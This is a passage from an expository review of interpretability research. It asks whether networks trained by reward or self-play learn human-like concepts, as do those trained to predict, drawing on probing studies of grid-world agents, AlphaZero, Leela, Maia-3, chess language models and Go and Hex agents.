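The encoder could satisfy this by giving every square the same vector, so a further term pushes randomly chosen squares apart.

Fang and Stachenfeld plotted the vectors for all 64 squares. With reward alone, the representation tended to stretch out around the rewarded square. With only the term that pushes squares apart, it spread the squares evenly but did not reflect which ones were neighbours. With the full predictive objective, the plot resembled a map of the grid. Units in $T$ became active in particular patches of the grid, as place cells in the hippocampus do. Such units were much rarer in agents without the predictive objective.

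The map helped when Fang and Stachenfeld moved the reward, and predicting further ahead helped more. But a good description of the old grid became a disadvantage when they kept the reward in place and scrambled which squares connected to which. Agents with the predictive objective then learned more slowly than agents that had only pushed the squares' representations apart. Prediction also stopped helping as moves became more random.

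In this grid, agents trained on reward alone had more silent units and separated the squares less than the others. The rodent's encoder, by contrast, separated frames more than any other network, so reward can evidently produce either kind of representation. A single goal that ten units can handle requires far fewer distinctions than controlling a complicated body in four tasks.

Learning about actions can also help description. *EgoAgent* (2025) presents a model that predicts what a person will see next and how they will move. Its image features gave 1.3 percentage points higher accuracy in classifying ImageNet photographs than those of DoRA, an earlier model trained on first-person video. The model learned actions from recorded human movement, so the improvement is a benefit of imitation rather than reward.

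### Do networks converge as they grow?

The rodent networks became less alike in deeper layers, but they were small. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data with different objectives become more alike as they get larger and perform better, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, images and text are the shadows, and the events that cause them are the reality.

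Huh and colleagues measured agreement by nearest neighbours. For each input, they found the ten other inputs that each network represents most similarly to it, and counted how many appear in both lists. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks agreed more with one another. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models when the language models were given captions and the vision models were given the matching pictures. The highest score was about 0.16, meaning that the two lists shared an average of about 1.6 of the ten neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01 with 1,024 pairs. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is strong agreement.

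None of the 78 models was a reinforcement learning agent. Sixty were ResNets trained by contrastive learning, which brings the representations of related inputs together and pushes others apart. Of the other eighteen, one was untrained and seventeen had learned by classifying images, filling in hidden patches, matching images with text or similar methods. The evidence for convergence across objectives therefore covers only different ways of learning to describe.

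The theory behind the hypothesis has the same gap. For an idealised contrastive learner, Huh and colleagues proved that the similarity of two events $a$ and $b$ approaches, apart from a constant,

$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that they occur close together. If umbrellas appear in 10% of scenes, wet streets in 20% and both in 8%, they occur together four times as often as chance would predict, so the similarity is $\log 4 \approx 1.4$. A learner that reads about the same scenes would arrive at the same number, provided that the text captures everything in them. Reward appears nowhere in the formula. Free and occupied taxis turn up on much the same streets in much the same weather, so this learner would represent them as nearly alike. For someone who wants a ride, they are opposites.

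Huh and colleagues offer a reason why agents might converge too. Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support one, so a wide enough range of tasks should leave few to choose from. They say their argument covers only systems optimised for many tasks, that special-purpose systems may take shortcuts, and that robotics doesn't yet have a standard way to represent the world. Their argument resembles the results on value-equivalent models, where extra goals helped only if they depended on something new.

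### What exactly converges

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) question how much even describing networks converge. They point out two ways in which size alone raises similarity scores. Under many measures, wider layers look more similar even when they are unrelated. Deeper networks offer more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report only the most similar pair. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the inputs many times and checking how high the scores went by chance. After this correction, most of the convergence in overall similarity disappeared. Agreement remained about which inputs are close neighbours, but not about how close they are.

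Size is unlikely to explain the differences among the rodent networks, since they all had the same layers and Lindsay and colleagues compared each layer with its counterpart. But the RSA scores depend on overall similarity, so the reward-trained network might share more close neighbours with the others than the scores indicate.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that such comparisons change both how far apart the inputs are and whether the measure concerns relations or exact distances at once. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) treat the measures as stricter and looser versions of agreement, and find that the training procedure and objective determine which versions hold reliably across runs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is still no consensus on what the networks are converging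 to.

A model's training objective and data can matter more than its size. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) found that a text model with 109 million parameters aligned more closely with vision models than a language model with 72 billion parameters did (0.184 compared with 0.154). The smaller model was trained on text that accompanied 940 million web images, using a method in which a network predicts representations instead of words.

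The newest evidence for convergence comes from how representations affect outputs. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds, for each word, the direction in a network's activity that most increases its tendency to produce that word. After a single rotation, directions from a text-only model also worked in a vision-language model. Adding one to the model's activity for part of an image changed the object it reported there. This is good evidence of shared naming concepts, but it doesn't test concepts for choosing actions, because the outputs are words and image labels.

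*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) comes closer to studying agents by comparing models that predict the results of actions, a case it describes as largely unexplored, but these models are still trained for prediction. Different reinforcement learning algorithms can also produce different representations, as DQN and PPO did in the labyrinth, so there may be no single representation that reward-trained networks converge on.

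John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a related idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis. In most physical systems, only a small summary of what happens in one place matters far away, much as temperature and pressure summarise the motion of gas molecules. Wentworth expects a wide range of learners, including people, to use such summaries as their concepts. His case is mainly theoretical, and he means the hypothesis to cover agents as well as predictors. It would explain why "tree" is useful to both a landscaper and a taxonomist. But an agent may still have no use for a summary that affects none of its goals, like the blinking lamp beside the maze. Testing the hypothesis properly would require training agents of increasing size on an increasing range of tasks and measuring whether their concepts converge with those of networks trained to predict.

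### Objects that people and networks confuse

There is more direct evidence of human-aligned concepts in networks trained to describe. In *Exploring Internal Representation of Self-Supervised Networks*, Kataoka, Nagano and Oizumi (2025) trained one ResNet by contrastive learning and another to name objects. They tested both on categories that neither had seen in training. For each new category, they averaged each network's activity for ten example pictures, then assigned every other picture to the category with the nearest average.

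A network's mistakes show which categories it represents as alike. Kataoka and colleagues compared these mistakes with those of about 2,750 people who sorted pictures into the same ten categories as quickly as they could. The rank correlation was about 0.8 to 0.9 throughout the contrastive network. For the network trained on names, it was about as high in the later layers but lower in the earlier ones. In a separate test with 50 new categories, both networks formed groups that largely matched broader human categories, but only the contrastive network had a clear group for reptiles.

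A network can therefore learn to group objects much as people do without being given the objects' names. However, Kataoka and colleagues measured confusions, and people may confuse two pictures because they look alike at low resolution, even if they consider the objects quite different. The people in the experiment were also naming things, which favours concepts used for naming, and the experiment did not include a reward-trained network for comparison.

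Training on many tasks may not by itself make a network more like the human visual system. *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations* (2026) compared two ways of training on many tasks, starting from each of four image networks. In one, the network learned the tasks together, and in the other, called meta-learning, it practised learning each new task from a few examples. Meta-learning gave better predictions of activity in every high-level visual area tested, and the choice of tasks seemed to matter less than the practice in learning them. If the same holds for agents, a virtual rodent that has to keep learning new tasks might develop more human-like concepts than one that has mastered the same four tasks.

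## Chess: self-play networks and networks trained on recorded games

Chess players have names for hundreds of features of a position, such as a pinned knight or an unsafe king, and short programs can compute many of them. Some chess networks have learned only by playing against themselves, and others only by predicting moves in recorded games. Chess is therefore well suited to testing whether a network needs human data to learn human concepts.

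### What AlphaZero learned without human games

AlphaZero learns chess from the rules, without human games. Its network receives the position as a stack of 8-by-8 grids, from the point of view of the player to move. Twelve grids show where each side's pawns, knights and other pieces stand, and others give castling rights and the seven previous positions. After twenty blocks of layers, the network outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the result. AlphaZero generates its own training games, choosing each move with a search of 800 simulations. The network learns to predict the move probabilities produced by the search and the final result of the game.

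McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in this network over a million training steps. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, an engine that scores positions with formulas written by people. Its terms include material (the value of each side's remaining pieces), king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). McGrath and colleagues added 116 narrower concepts, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen.

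For each concept, they trained a linear probe on every block at many points in training, using positions from human games. A block has 16,384 activations, so they penalised the probes for relying on many of them. If $c_m$ is the concept's true value in test position $m$, $\hat c_m$ the probe's prediction and $\bar c$ the average value, the score is

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat c_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar c)^2}.$$

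A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. McGrath and colleagues plotted the score by block and training step in what they call a what-when-where plot, which shows what concept the network has, when it appears in training, and where in the network it appears. As baselines, they also trained probes on the raw board input and on random target values.

Many concepts were easier to read from the network than from the input. For Stockfish's overall score of the position, $r^2$ was very low early in training, began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps, and exceeded 0.75 in the tenth block by 64,000 steps. From about 32,000 steps, many other concepts became easier to read. A second training run gave very similar plots.

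Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, and their accuracy rose with depth in the network. The network must therefore compute some of the opponent's options itself, before any search begins. Stockfish's score for threats, by contrast, was easiest to read from an early block of a well-trained network and much harder to read from later ones. The later blocks may have used the information and then discarded it, since a network trained for acting doesn't have to keep information it has already used, or they may have encoded it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

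To find out which concepts mattered for AlphaZero's own evaluation, McGrath and colleagues predicted its value output $v$ from the concepts:

$$\hat v = \tanh\Big(\sum_j w_j c_j + b\Big).$$

The weights $w_j$ changed during training. Material began to matter at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at about 32,000. By about 128,000 steps, when the formula included only piece counts, the weights had settled close to the piece values that beginners learn.

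Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the study, had reached a similar view before seeing these results, based on games between versions of the network from different stages of training. He thought the version from 32,000 training steps beat the one from 16,000 because it evaluated material better, and that the main improvement by 64,000 steps was in king safety.

### Where the probes failed

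Some concepts were hard to read at any stage, especially those about pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a player's bishop. The penalty on the probes may partly explain this. Suppose the network activates a unit at the queen's square when the queen can be captured. A probe needs a weight for every square where this might happen, but the penalty tends to remove the weights for rarer squares. The probe will then miss some cases even though the network represents all of them.

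The largest errors of the probe for Stockfish's overall score included twelve positions that it rated more highly for White than Stockfish did. In all twelve, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a capture that is about to happen, because Stockfish's search follows exchanges to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account. The network had a concept close to Stockfish's but adapted to how AlphaZero uses it.

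These results show that human chess concepts can arise without human games, but not that AlphaZero uses each concept a probe can read. McGrath and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and point out that it is hard to change one chess concept without changing others. For instance, if a queen shields its king from an enemy rook, moving the queen out of the rook's reach would put the king in check.

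### Concepts that human games may lack

All of these probes began with concepts that people already had. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, instead searched AlphaZero's plans for concepts that people could learn.

They chose positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. From each position, they compared the sequence of moves that the search preferred with sequences it considered worse. If $z_t^+$ is the network's activity after $t$ moves of the preferred sequence and $z_t^-$ its activity after $t$ moves of a worse one, they looked for a direction $v$ that satisfied

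$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T.$$

The inequality required the preferred plan to have at least as much of the concept as the alternative at every step. Minimising the sum of the absolute weights kept the direction simple. The inequality was also reversed to find things that AlphaZero's plans avoided.

Many of these directions might apply to only one position, or match something people already knew. Schut and colleagues first tested whether another network could learn them. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. It was trained on some of these positions and tested on how well it predicted the final version's moves in others. In the examples they report, it improved much more than a student trained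 on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the directions.

The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from human games and as many from AlphaZero's games through the same network. At the end of the network's main body, its activity spanned 7,857 independent directions for the human positions and 8,269 for AlphaZero's. They kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than directions from human games did, no matter how many directions they allowed. This removed another 27.1%. The test is indirect because a player may understand an idea that seldom appears in recorded games.

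Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, though the study doesn't match names to scores. The final version of the study appeared in 2025. The scores in the 2023 preprint were:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
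| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each test had four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, so the fourth player's improvement amounts to a single puzzle. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle on this concept, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had wanted to play it to immediately. The pawn move weakened Black's king, which made a later queen sacrifice possible. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept at first and two of four afterwards. Another player found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle about gaining space by giving up material, but missed it in a later one.

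The results suggest that strong players can learn from AlphaZero's plans, but not necessarily that they learn the specific concepts. Studying any set of AlphaZero's solutions might have taught the grandmasters to give less weight to material and more to space and active pieces. Schut and colleagues ruled out a similar explanation for the student network by training it on random positions, but they did not run a comparable test with the grandmasters. Differences in difficulty between the two sets of puzzles could also explain some of the improvement.

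### Finding the board in a list of moves

Networks trained on game records are often given only the moves, not the board. Othello-GPT was trained this way, yet linear probes could classify each square as the current player's, the opponent's or empty. This version was trained on 16 million games of random legal moves. Another version, trained on 132,921 games between people, gave poor results, which raised the possibility that a network learns the board only from large artificial datasets.

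Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the human dataset had been too small. He trained small language models on 16 million human games from Lichess, an online chess site. The models saw each game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character. The larger model, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest setting of Stockfish 16, rated about 1,300 Elo. Elo ratings measure playing strength, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%.

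Karvonen trained a linear probe for each square to choose between thirteen possibilities: empty, or one of six kinds of piece belonging to either player. The probes were right on 99.6% of squares in new games, compared with 74.7% for probes trained on a network with random weights. As in Othello, the probes labelled pieces as "mine" and "yours".

He then tested whether the model used this information. He chose a piece the model was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece on that square from the model's activity, leaving the text of the game unchanged. The edit raised the share of the model's moves that would be legal on a board without the piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. It also made the positions of some other pieces less distinct.

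### Why a predictor needs to know who is playing

A model that predicts human games has to predict mistakes. The same position can call for different predictions depending on the player's skill, which the position alone doesn't reveal. If $k$ stands for skill, the best prediction is

$$P(\text{move} \mid \text{game so far}) = \sum_k P(\text{move} \mid \text{position}, k)\, P(k \mid \text{game so far}).$$

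Suppose strong players find a saving move 90% of the time and weak players 40%, and half of all players are strong. With no other information, a model should give the move a probability of 65%. Now suppose the player has given away a queen, which 20% of weak players and 2% of strong ones would have done by this point. The player is then about 91% likely to be weak, and the probability of the saving move drops to about 45%.

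Karvonen found evidence that his models estimate skill in this way. A probe distinguished players rated below 1,550 from those above 2,050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a network with random weights. He also calculated the model's average activity in games between strong players minus its average in games between weak ones. Subtracting this difference from the model's activity cut its score against Stockfish from 69.6% to 11.9%, while adding it raised the score only to 72.3%.

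Adding the direction helped far more when a game began with twenty random moves, raising the larger model's score from 16.7% to 43.2%. The skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as weak play. The random moves had apparently led the model to predict more weak play, although it could play better.

AlphaZero has no comparable reason to estimate skill. It plays against itself and learns to predict the move its search prefers, regardless of who made the earlier moves, so the game's history is less useful for this. Giving AlphaZero the previous few positions improves its play only marginally, whereas Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found in *Chessformer* that including seven previous positions substantially improved predictions of human moves.

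A model that predicts human games also has to represent preferences that don't affect the result. Each of four AlphaZero training runs settled on one of two replies to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Two runs gave one reply a probability of at least 85%, and the other two runs gave the other reply at least 88%. McGrath and colleagues see no major theoretical difference between the replies, so training for reward gives AlphaZero little reason to prefer either. A model trained to predict human moves has to learn how often people choose each one.

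Only the predictor needs a concept of skill in these cases, because AlphaZero always plays against itself. A program rewarded for beating people of mixed ability could benefit from recognising a beginner and setting a trap. Schut and colleagues note that human players sometimes do something similar, choosing complicated positions in the hope that their opponent will go wrong. A probe might be able to detect a player's skill from AlphaZero's activity, since weak players leave their pieces in bad places, but that wouldn't mean AlphaZero had any use for that information.

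### Maia-3: choosing the player's rating

Karvonen's models had to infer skill from the moves, but Maia-3, Monroe and colleagues' human-move predictor, gets both players' ratings as inputs, as well as the current board and the seven previous positions. It predicts 57.1% of the moves people play in online blitz games, compared with 55.9% for the best earlier system. Its sparse features include tactical concepts such as pins and forks (a fork is an attack by one piece on two others at once).

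Because the rating is an input, a researcher can change the level of play without changing the weights or the position. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, used this to study where the computation behind a move takes place. The network had eight layers, each with sixteen attention heads, which are components that pass information between squares. Litman removed one head at a time and measured how much the network's raw score for a move changed. If $m_l$ is the total change caused by heads in layer $l$, the average depth of the computation is

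$$\frac{\sum_l l\, m_l}{\sum_l m_l}.$$

As the rating rose from 700 to 2,500, this depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks of the king and queen, and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. These figures include only positions where the fork was always the network's first choice. One head in an early layer contributed about the same amount at every rating, while two heads in later layers became four to eight times as important for knight forks. At least one of them seemed to follow the geometry of knight moves.

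The depth also increased for blunders, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even though the network became less likely to play them, so growing confidence in a move can't explain the shift. Litman compares the result with evidence that stronger human players plan further ahead, but a deeper layer doesn't necessarily mean a longer plan. The depth increased no more for the first move of a checkmate in three than for a checkmate in one. The study covers only attention heads, and its main results come from a single network.

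Maia-3 did not discover skill, since Monroe and colleagues supplied it. But Litman's result shows that a network can choose the same fork through a different mix of components depending on whose play it is predicting. A probe for forks might therefore give different results at different ratings.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. Its recent networks are transformers that treat each square as a separate token, as Maia-3 does. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found evidence that one of these networks looks ahead without external search. They used puzzles with one best three-move sequence, made up of the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek repeated the three tests from that study in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025).

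Disturbing the network's activity at the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect on its choice of first move. One attention head carried information from that square back to the destination of the first move, and cutting this link often made the network much less likely to choose the correct move. A probe could also identify the third move with up to 90% accuracy on puzzles the network solved. Researchers have also found planning in networks trained on the puzzle game Sokoban.

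Sandmann and colleagues then looked for puzzles that the network seemed to solve and then get wrong. They passed each layer's activity straight to the move output to see what the network would have played if it had stopped there. In 8,648 of the puzzles that met their criteria, some middle layer gave the correct move but the final output didn't. The network still showed signs of look-ahead on these "forgotten" puzzles, where a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy.

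The network tended to reject bold moves. About 87% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the final choice was a quiet move. Later layers also gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the activity of a late layer to reduce the weight given to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

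This is good evidence that a preference for safe moves contributes to the errors. It is weaker evidence that the change revealed answers the network had already found, because with the same change the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Good moves in puzzles are often aggressive, so a shift toward aggressive moves should help whether or not a layer had already found the answer. The final layer still improves play overall. In a tournament between the moves chosen at different layers, the final output had an Elo rating of 2,268, compared with 1,670 one layer earlier.

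The training objective doesn't explain the errors either. Leela's network learns to match the moves its search selects, and on these puzzles an average of 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move. Sandmann and colleagues think such positions probably never occurred in training, so the network applied patterns that usually work. In this respect, Leela's move output resembles imitation learning. It learns from regularities in recorded play, but that play is Leela's own, corrected by search and game results.

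### Tracing a missed checkmate

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined Leela in more detail by breaking down both its attention layers and the layers between them into sparse features. They used simple programs to check proposed names for some of these features, measuring precision (the share of a feature's activations that fit its name) and recall (the share of fitting cases in which the feature was active).

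| Proposed meaning | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| A piece that one's own pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| An exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| A check that forces the loss of a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |

The names fit simple concepts better than complicated ones. Low recall may mean the network divides a human concept into several narrower ones, each with its own feature. Three chess players rated how consistent the features were. Features from the layers between the attention layers averaged 4.15 out of 5, compared with 2.05 for ordinary units.

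Lin and colleagues traced the reasons for a move by finding the features whose removal most changed the move's probability, then measuring how these features affected one another. In one position, White could checkmate by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, and gave 35.8% to another move, a pawn capture. The trace for the checkmate included features for the white bishop that supported the queen and for the black rook that defended the pawn. Lin and colleagues attribute the checkmate's low probability to features that gave too much weight to a defensive role of one of White's pawns.

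This agrees with the preference for safety that Sandmann and colleagues found, although it comes from a single position. The traces also reflected the network's design. Information about a move gradually collected on the piece's starting and destination squares, which Leela's output layer compares.

### Whose games, and what input

Both kinds of training produced human-aligned concepts. But we can't tell from these studies which kind produces them more readily, because the networks also differ in their inputs and in whose games they learn from.

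| Network | Input | Moves it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero and Leela | the board | those its own search prefers |
| Karvonen's models | the text of the moves | those people played |
| Maia-3 | the board and both ratings | those people played |

Finding the positions of the pieces inside Karvonen's models shows that they learned to work out the board from text, but the same finding in AlphaZero would not show learning because AlphaZero receives the positions as input. This input and its far greater playing strength could also explain why AlphaZero has concepts such as "this queen can be captured", so their presence doesn't show that training on reward is better than training on recorded games at producing such concepts.

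Human players' concepts of material and king safety affect the moves they choose, so a model trained to predict those moves can improve its predictions by learning the same concepts. AlphaZero learned from self-play instead of human games, so the fact that it also learned these concepts is stronger evidence that they are useful for playing chess. However, McGrath and colleagues looked for them only in positions from human games.

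Testing on human games can also make a model's knowledge of the board look better than it is. In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained several kinds of network on 10 million human games to output the exact position after every move. Most of the improvement on new human games came by about 18 million parameters, but the designs still differed clearly at about 40 million when tested on games of the same length made up of random legal moves. Some networks that seem to know the rules may therefore rely partly on where pieces usually stand in human games. Karvonen tested his board probes on human games, so their 99.6% accuracy may not hold for unusual positions.

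A fairer comparison is possible with networks that already exist. Monroe and colleagues trained a network with Maia-3's design on recorded games that Leela had played against itself. Like Maia-3, this network takes the board as input and learns from a fixed collection of games, but it predicts the moves chosen by Leela's search instead of people's moves. A crosscoder could show which features the two networks share, if it accounted for their different sizes and Maia-3's rating inputs. If features for forks and king safety appeared in both networks, but features for typical human mistakes appeared only in Maia-3, the difference would probably come from whose moves each network learned to predict. In Go, researchers have already run matched probes on a self-play network and one trained on human games.

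## Go and Hex: concepts that are present and concepts that are used

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround the larger area. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Players call these points the group's liberties, and a group with one liberty left is in *atari*. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) uses Go's large vocabulary of such terms to compare a network that imitates recorded games with one trained by self-play.

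### The same probes for two networks

The imitation network learned to predict the moves in 228,000 games. The self-play network was ELF OpenGo, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero.

One set of labels came from the Go Teaching Ladder, a service through which volunteers commented on the games of weaker players. Tomlin and colleagues took 9,524 of these games, with 458,182 comments, and recorded which of thirty common Go terms each comment mentioned. The other labels came from short programs that looked for four patterns on the board:

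- walls: at least four stones in a row
- eyes: empty points enclosed by stones of one colour
- cuts: moves that keep two of the opponent's groups apart
- ladders: chases in which a group keeps escaping by one step while the attacker keeps putting it back in atari, sometimes across the whole board

They trained linear probes on every layer of both networks and kept the score from the best layer. The score is the probability that a probe gives a higher rating to a random position with the label than to a random position without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score of 1 means every position with the label ranks above every position without it.

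| Label | Imitation network | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four board patterns | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Average of the thirty terms in comments | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| "Pincer" (an attack on a stone approaching a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| "Ko" (a capture that the players could repeat for ever) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| "Eye" | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| "Overplay" (an overly aggressive move) | 0.64 | 0.70 |
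| "Reading" (calculating a sequence of moves) | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| "Up" (towards the centre) | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The self-play network scored higher on 24 of the 30 terms, but the gap exceeded 0.04 only for ko, eye and overplay. The two networks' scores correlated at 0.97 across terms. In both networks, the board patterns were easiest to read in early layers, while the terms from comments were easiest to read in later ones.

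The networks may have the concepts despite the low scores for comments. Reviewers often leave an atari unmentioned because both players can see it, and they sometimes mention one that never happened in the game. Suppose half of all positions contain an atari, and reviewers mention it in 10% of those positions and in 1% of the others. A probe that detected atari perfectly would score only about 0.72 at predicting the comments.

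### How much the near-tie can support

The labels alone could produce much of the 0.97 correlation. Pincers occur in recognisable corner positions, while "up" has many ordinary meanings, so almost any network that plays Go would score better on "pincer" than on "up". Tomlin and colleagues also tested sixty control words. Most were harder to predict than the Go terms, but "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than nearly all the Go terms. A probe can evidently do well on a word that names no Go concept if reviewers tend to use it in certain kinds of position. The imitation network did score significantly better than an untrained network of the same design, so training had made the terms easier to predict.

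The two networks also differed in design, input and strength. The self-play network received some of the game's history, which may help it recognise a ko fight. The imitation network instead received the number of liberties of each group. Tomlin and colleagues suggest that these inputs may explain the gaps for ko, eye and atari. But a count of liberties should have made atari easier for the imitation network, which scored lower on it than the self-play network (0.69 against 0.73). Inputs don't explain the gap for overplay, but strength might, because recognising an overplay often requires seeing how to punish it, and the imitation network played only at the level of a good amateur.

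Playing strength is hard to equalise. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) note in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that Go programs trained only by imitation had not got past the middle ranks of expert players, even when they learned from masters' games.

Like AlphaZero's chess concepts, the near-tie is good evidence that a network can learn human concepts without human games. It also makes a large advantage for either kind of training unlikely, unless the other differences cancelled it. Both networks output moves, so the result fits the idea that a network's output shapes its concepts more than the source of correction does. But two networks can use equally readable concepts differently, and these probes can't detect that.

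### Testing use in Hex

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) tested which concepts were present in an AlphaZero agent that plays Hex, and which of them the agent used. In Hex, players take turns filling the cells of a hexagonal grid, and the first to join their own two sides of the board with an unbroken chain wins. There are no captures or draws. The agent had learned by self-play on a nine-by-nine board. Its network received the board as a flat list of cells, so it had to learn which cells were neighbours.

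The simplest Hex concept is the bridge. Two pieces form a bridge if two empty cells lie between them and each of these cells touches both pieces. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other, so the pieces are effectively connected. Lovering and colleagues tested the bridge, three larger connecting patterns, connections to the edge, and two situations that arise in ladders. They also tested two concepts about where not to play. A dead cell can't affect the result, whoever fills it. A captured cell effectively belongs to one player, because that player can make any opposing move there useless.

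For the probes, they generated 2,500 boards per concept, some with the pattern and some with its pieces scattered. To measure selectivity, they rearranged the cells of every board by a fixed rule and trained new probes as a control. The rearranged boards contained the same information but made no sense as Hex positions.

For each of the connecting and ladder concepts, they also built 100 positions in which the agent had to use the concept immediately or lose. The threat of losing was necessary because the agent's reward depends only on who wins, not on how quickly. In one position where the agent could win at once, its search usually chose a slower win. An agent that ignores a bridge while it is winning may still know what a bridge is. For dead and captured cells, they tested whether the agent ever filled one while playing the game out against itself.

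| Concept | Probes | Play at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Bridges and other connections | clearly better than the control | the agent used them to win |
| Ladder situations | accurate, but little better than the control | the agent used them to win |
| Dead and captured cells | weaker than for most other concepts | the agent played useless moves in 25% of tests |

Ladders show how a control can make a concept look weaker than it is. They occur along the edges and have few possible arrangements, so a probe could recognise them even on the rearranged boards. The low selectivity is therefore weak evidence of whether the network represents ladders. The agent also handled them well.

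The failures with dead cells may come from the reward. Filling a dead cell wastes a turn, which loses a close game but makes no difference once the result is certain. The reward therefore discourages the move in some positions but not in others, whereas a person who has learned the concept would probably find it pointless in all of them. Lovering and colleagues leave open whether the agent fails to recognize dead cells or recognizes them and fills them anyway when the result won't change. A fair test would use only positions where the wasted turn loses the game.

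The two kinds of test also gave different results for when the agent learned. Its play in the forced positions began to improve about halfway through training. The moves its search chose improved before the network's own first choices did and before the probes became more accurate. Lovering and colleagues conclude that search discovers the concepts first, and the network then acquires them by learning to match the search.

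However, a search can pass these tests without any concept of a bridge by trying the available moves until it finds one that doesn't lose. Every forced position also required the agent to stop a chain that was about to win, so a general habit of blocking might have been enough. The agent did do better with some concepts than with others, though. Lovering and colleagues didn't change the network's activity to see whether its moves changed, so they didn't show that the agent's play depends on the concepts the probes found.

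### A shape that Go programs misjudge

In Go, a group with two separate eyes is safe from capture because the opponent can't fill both at once. Any strong program has to judge which groups are safe. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a kind of group that KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, misjudges. An adversary, a program trained only to beat KataGo, gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically predicts with over 99% confidence that it will win until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

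The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo's search examined 4,096 positions per move, and 72% when it examined ten million, yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the adversary's games and beat a leading KataGo bot even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. KataGo is far stronger in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, started with two extra stones when he beat it by two games to one in July 2026, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

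The adversary also won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo without having trained against it, and people have beaten ELF with the same trick. ELF is the self-play network in which Tomlin and colleagues could read "eye" and "alive" better than in the imitation network. Their probes used positions from ordinary games, where large rings are rare, so a good score doesn't mean that the concept extends to a ring.

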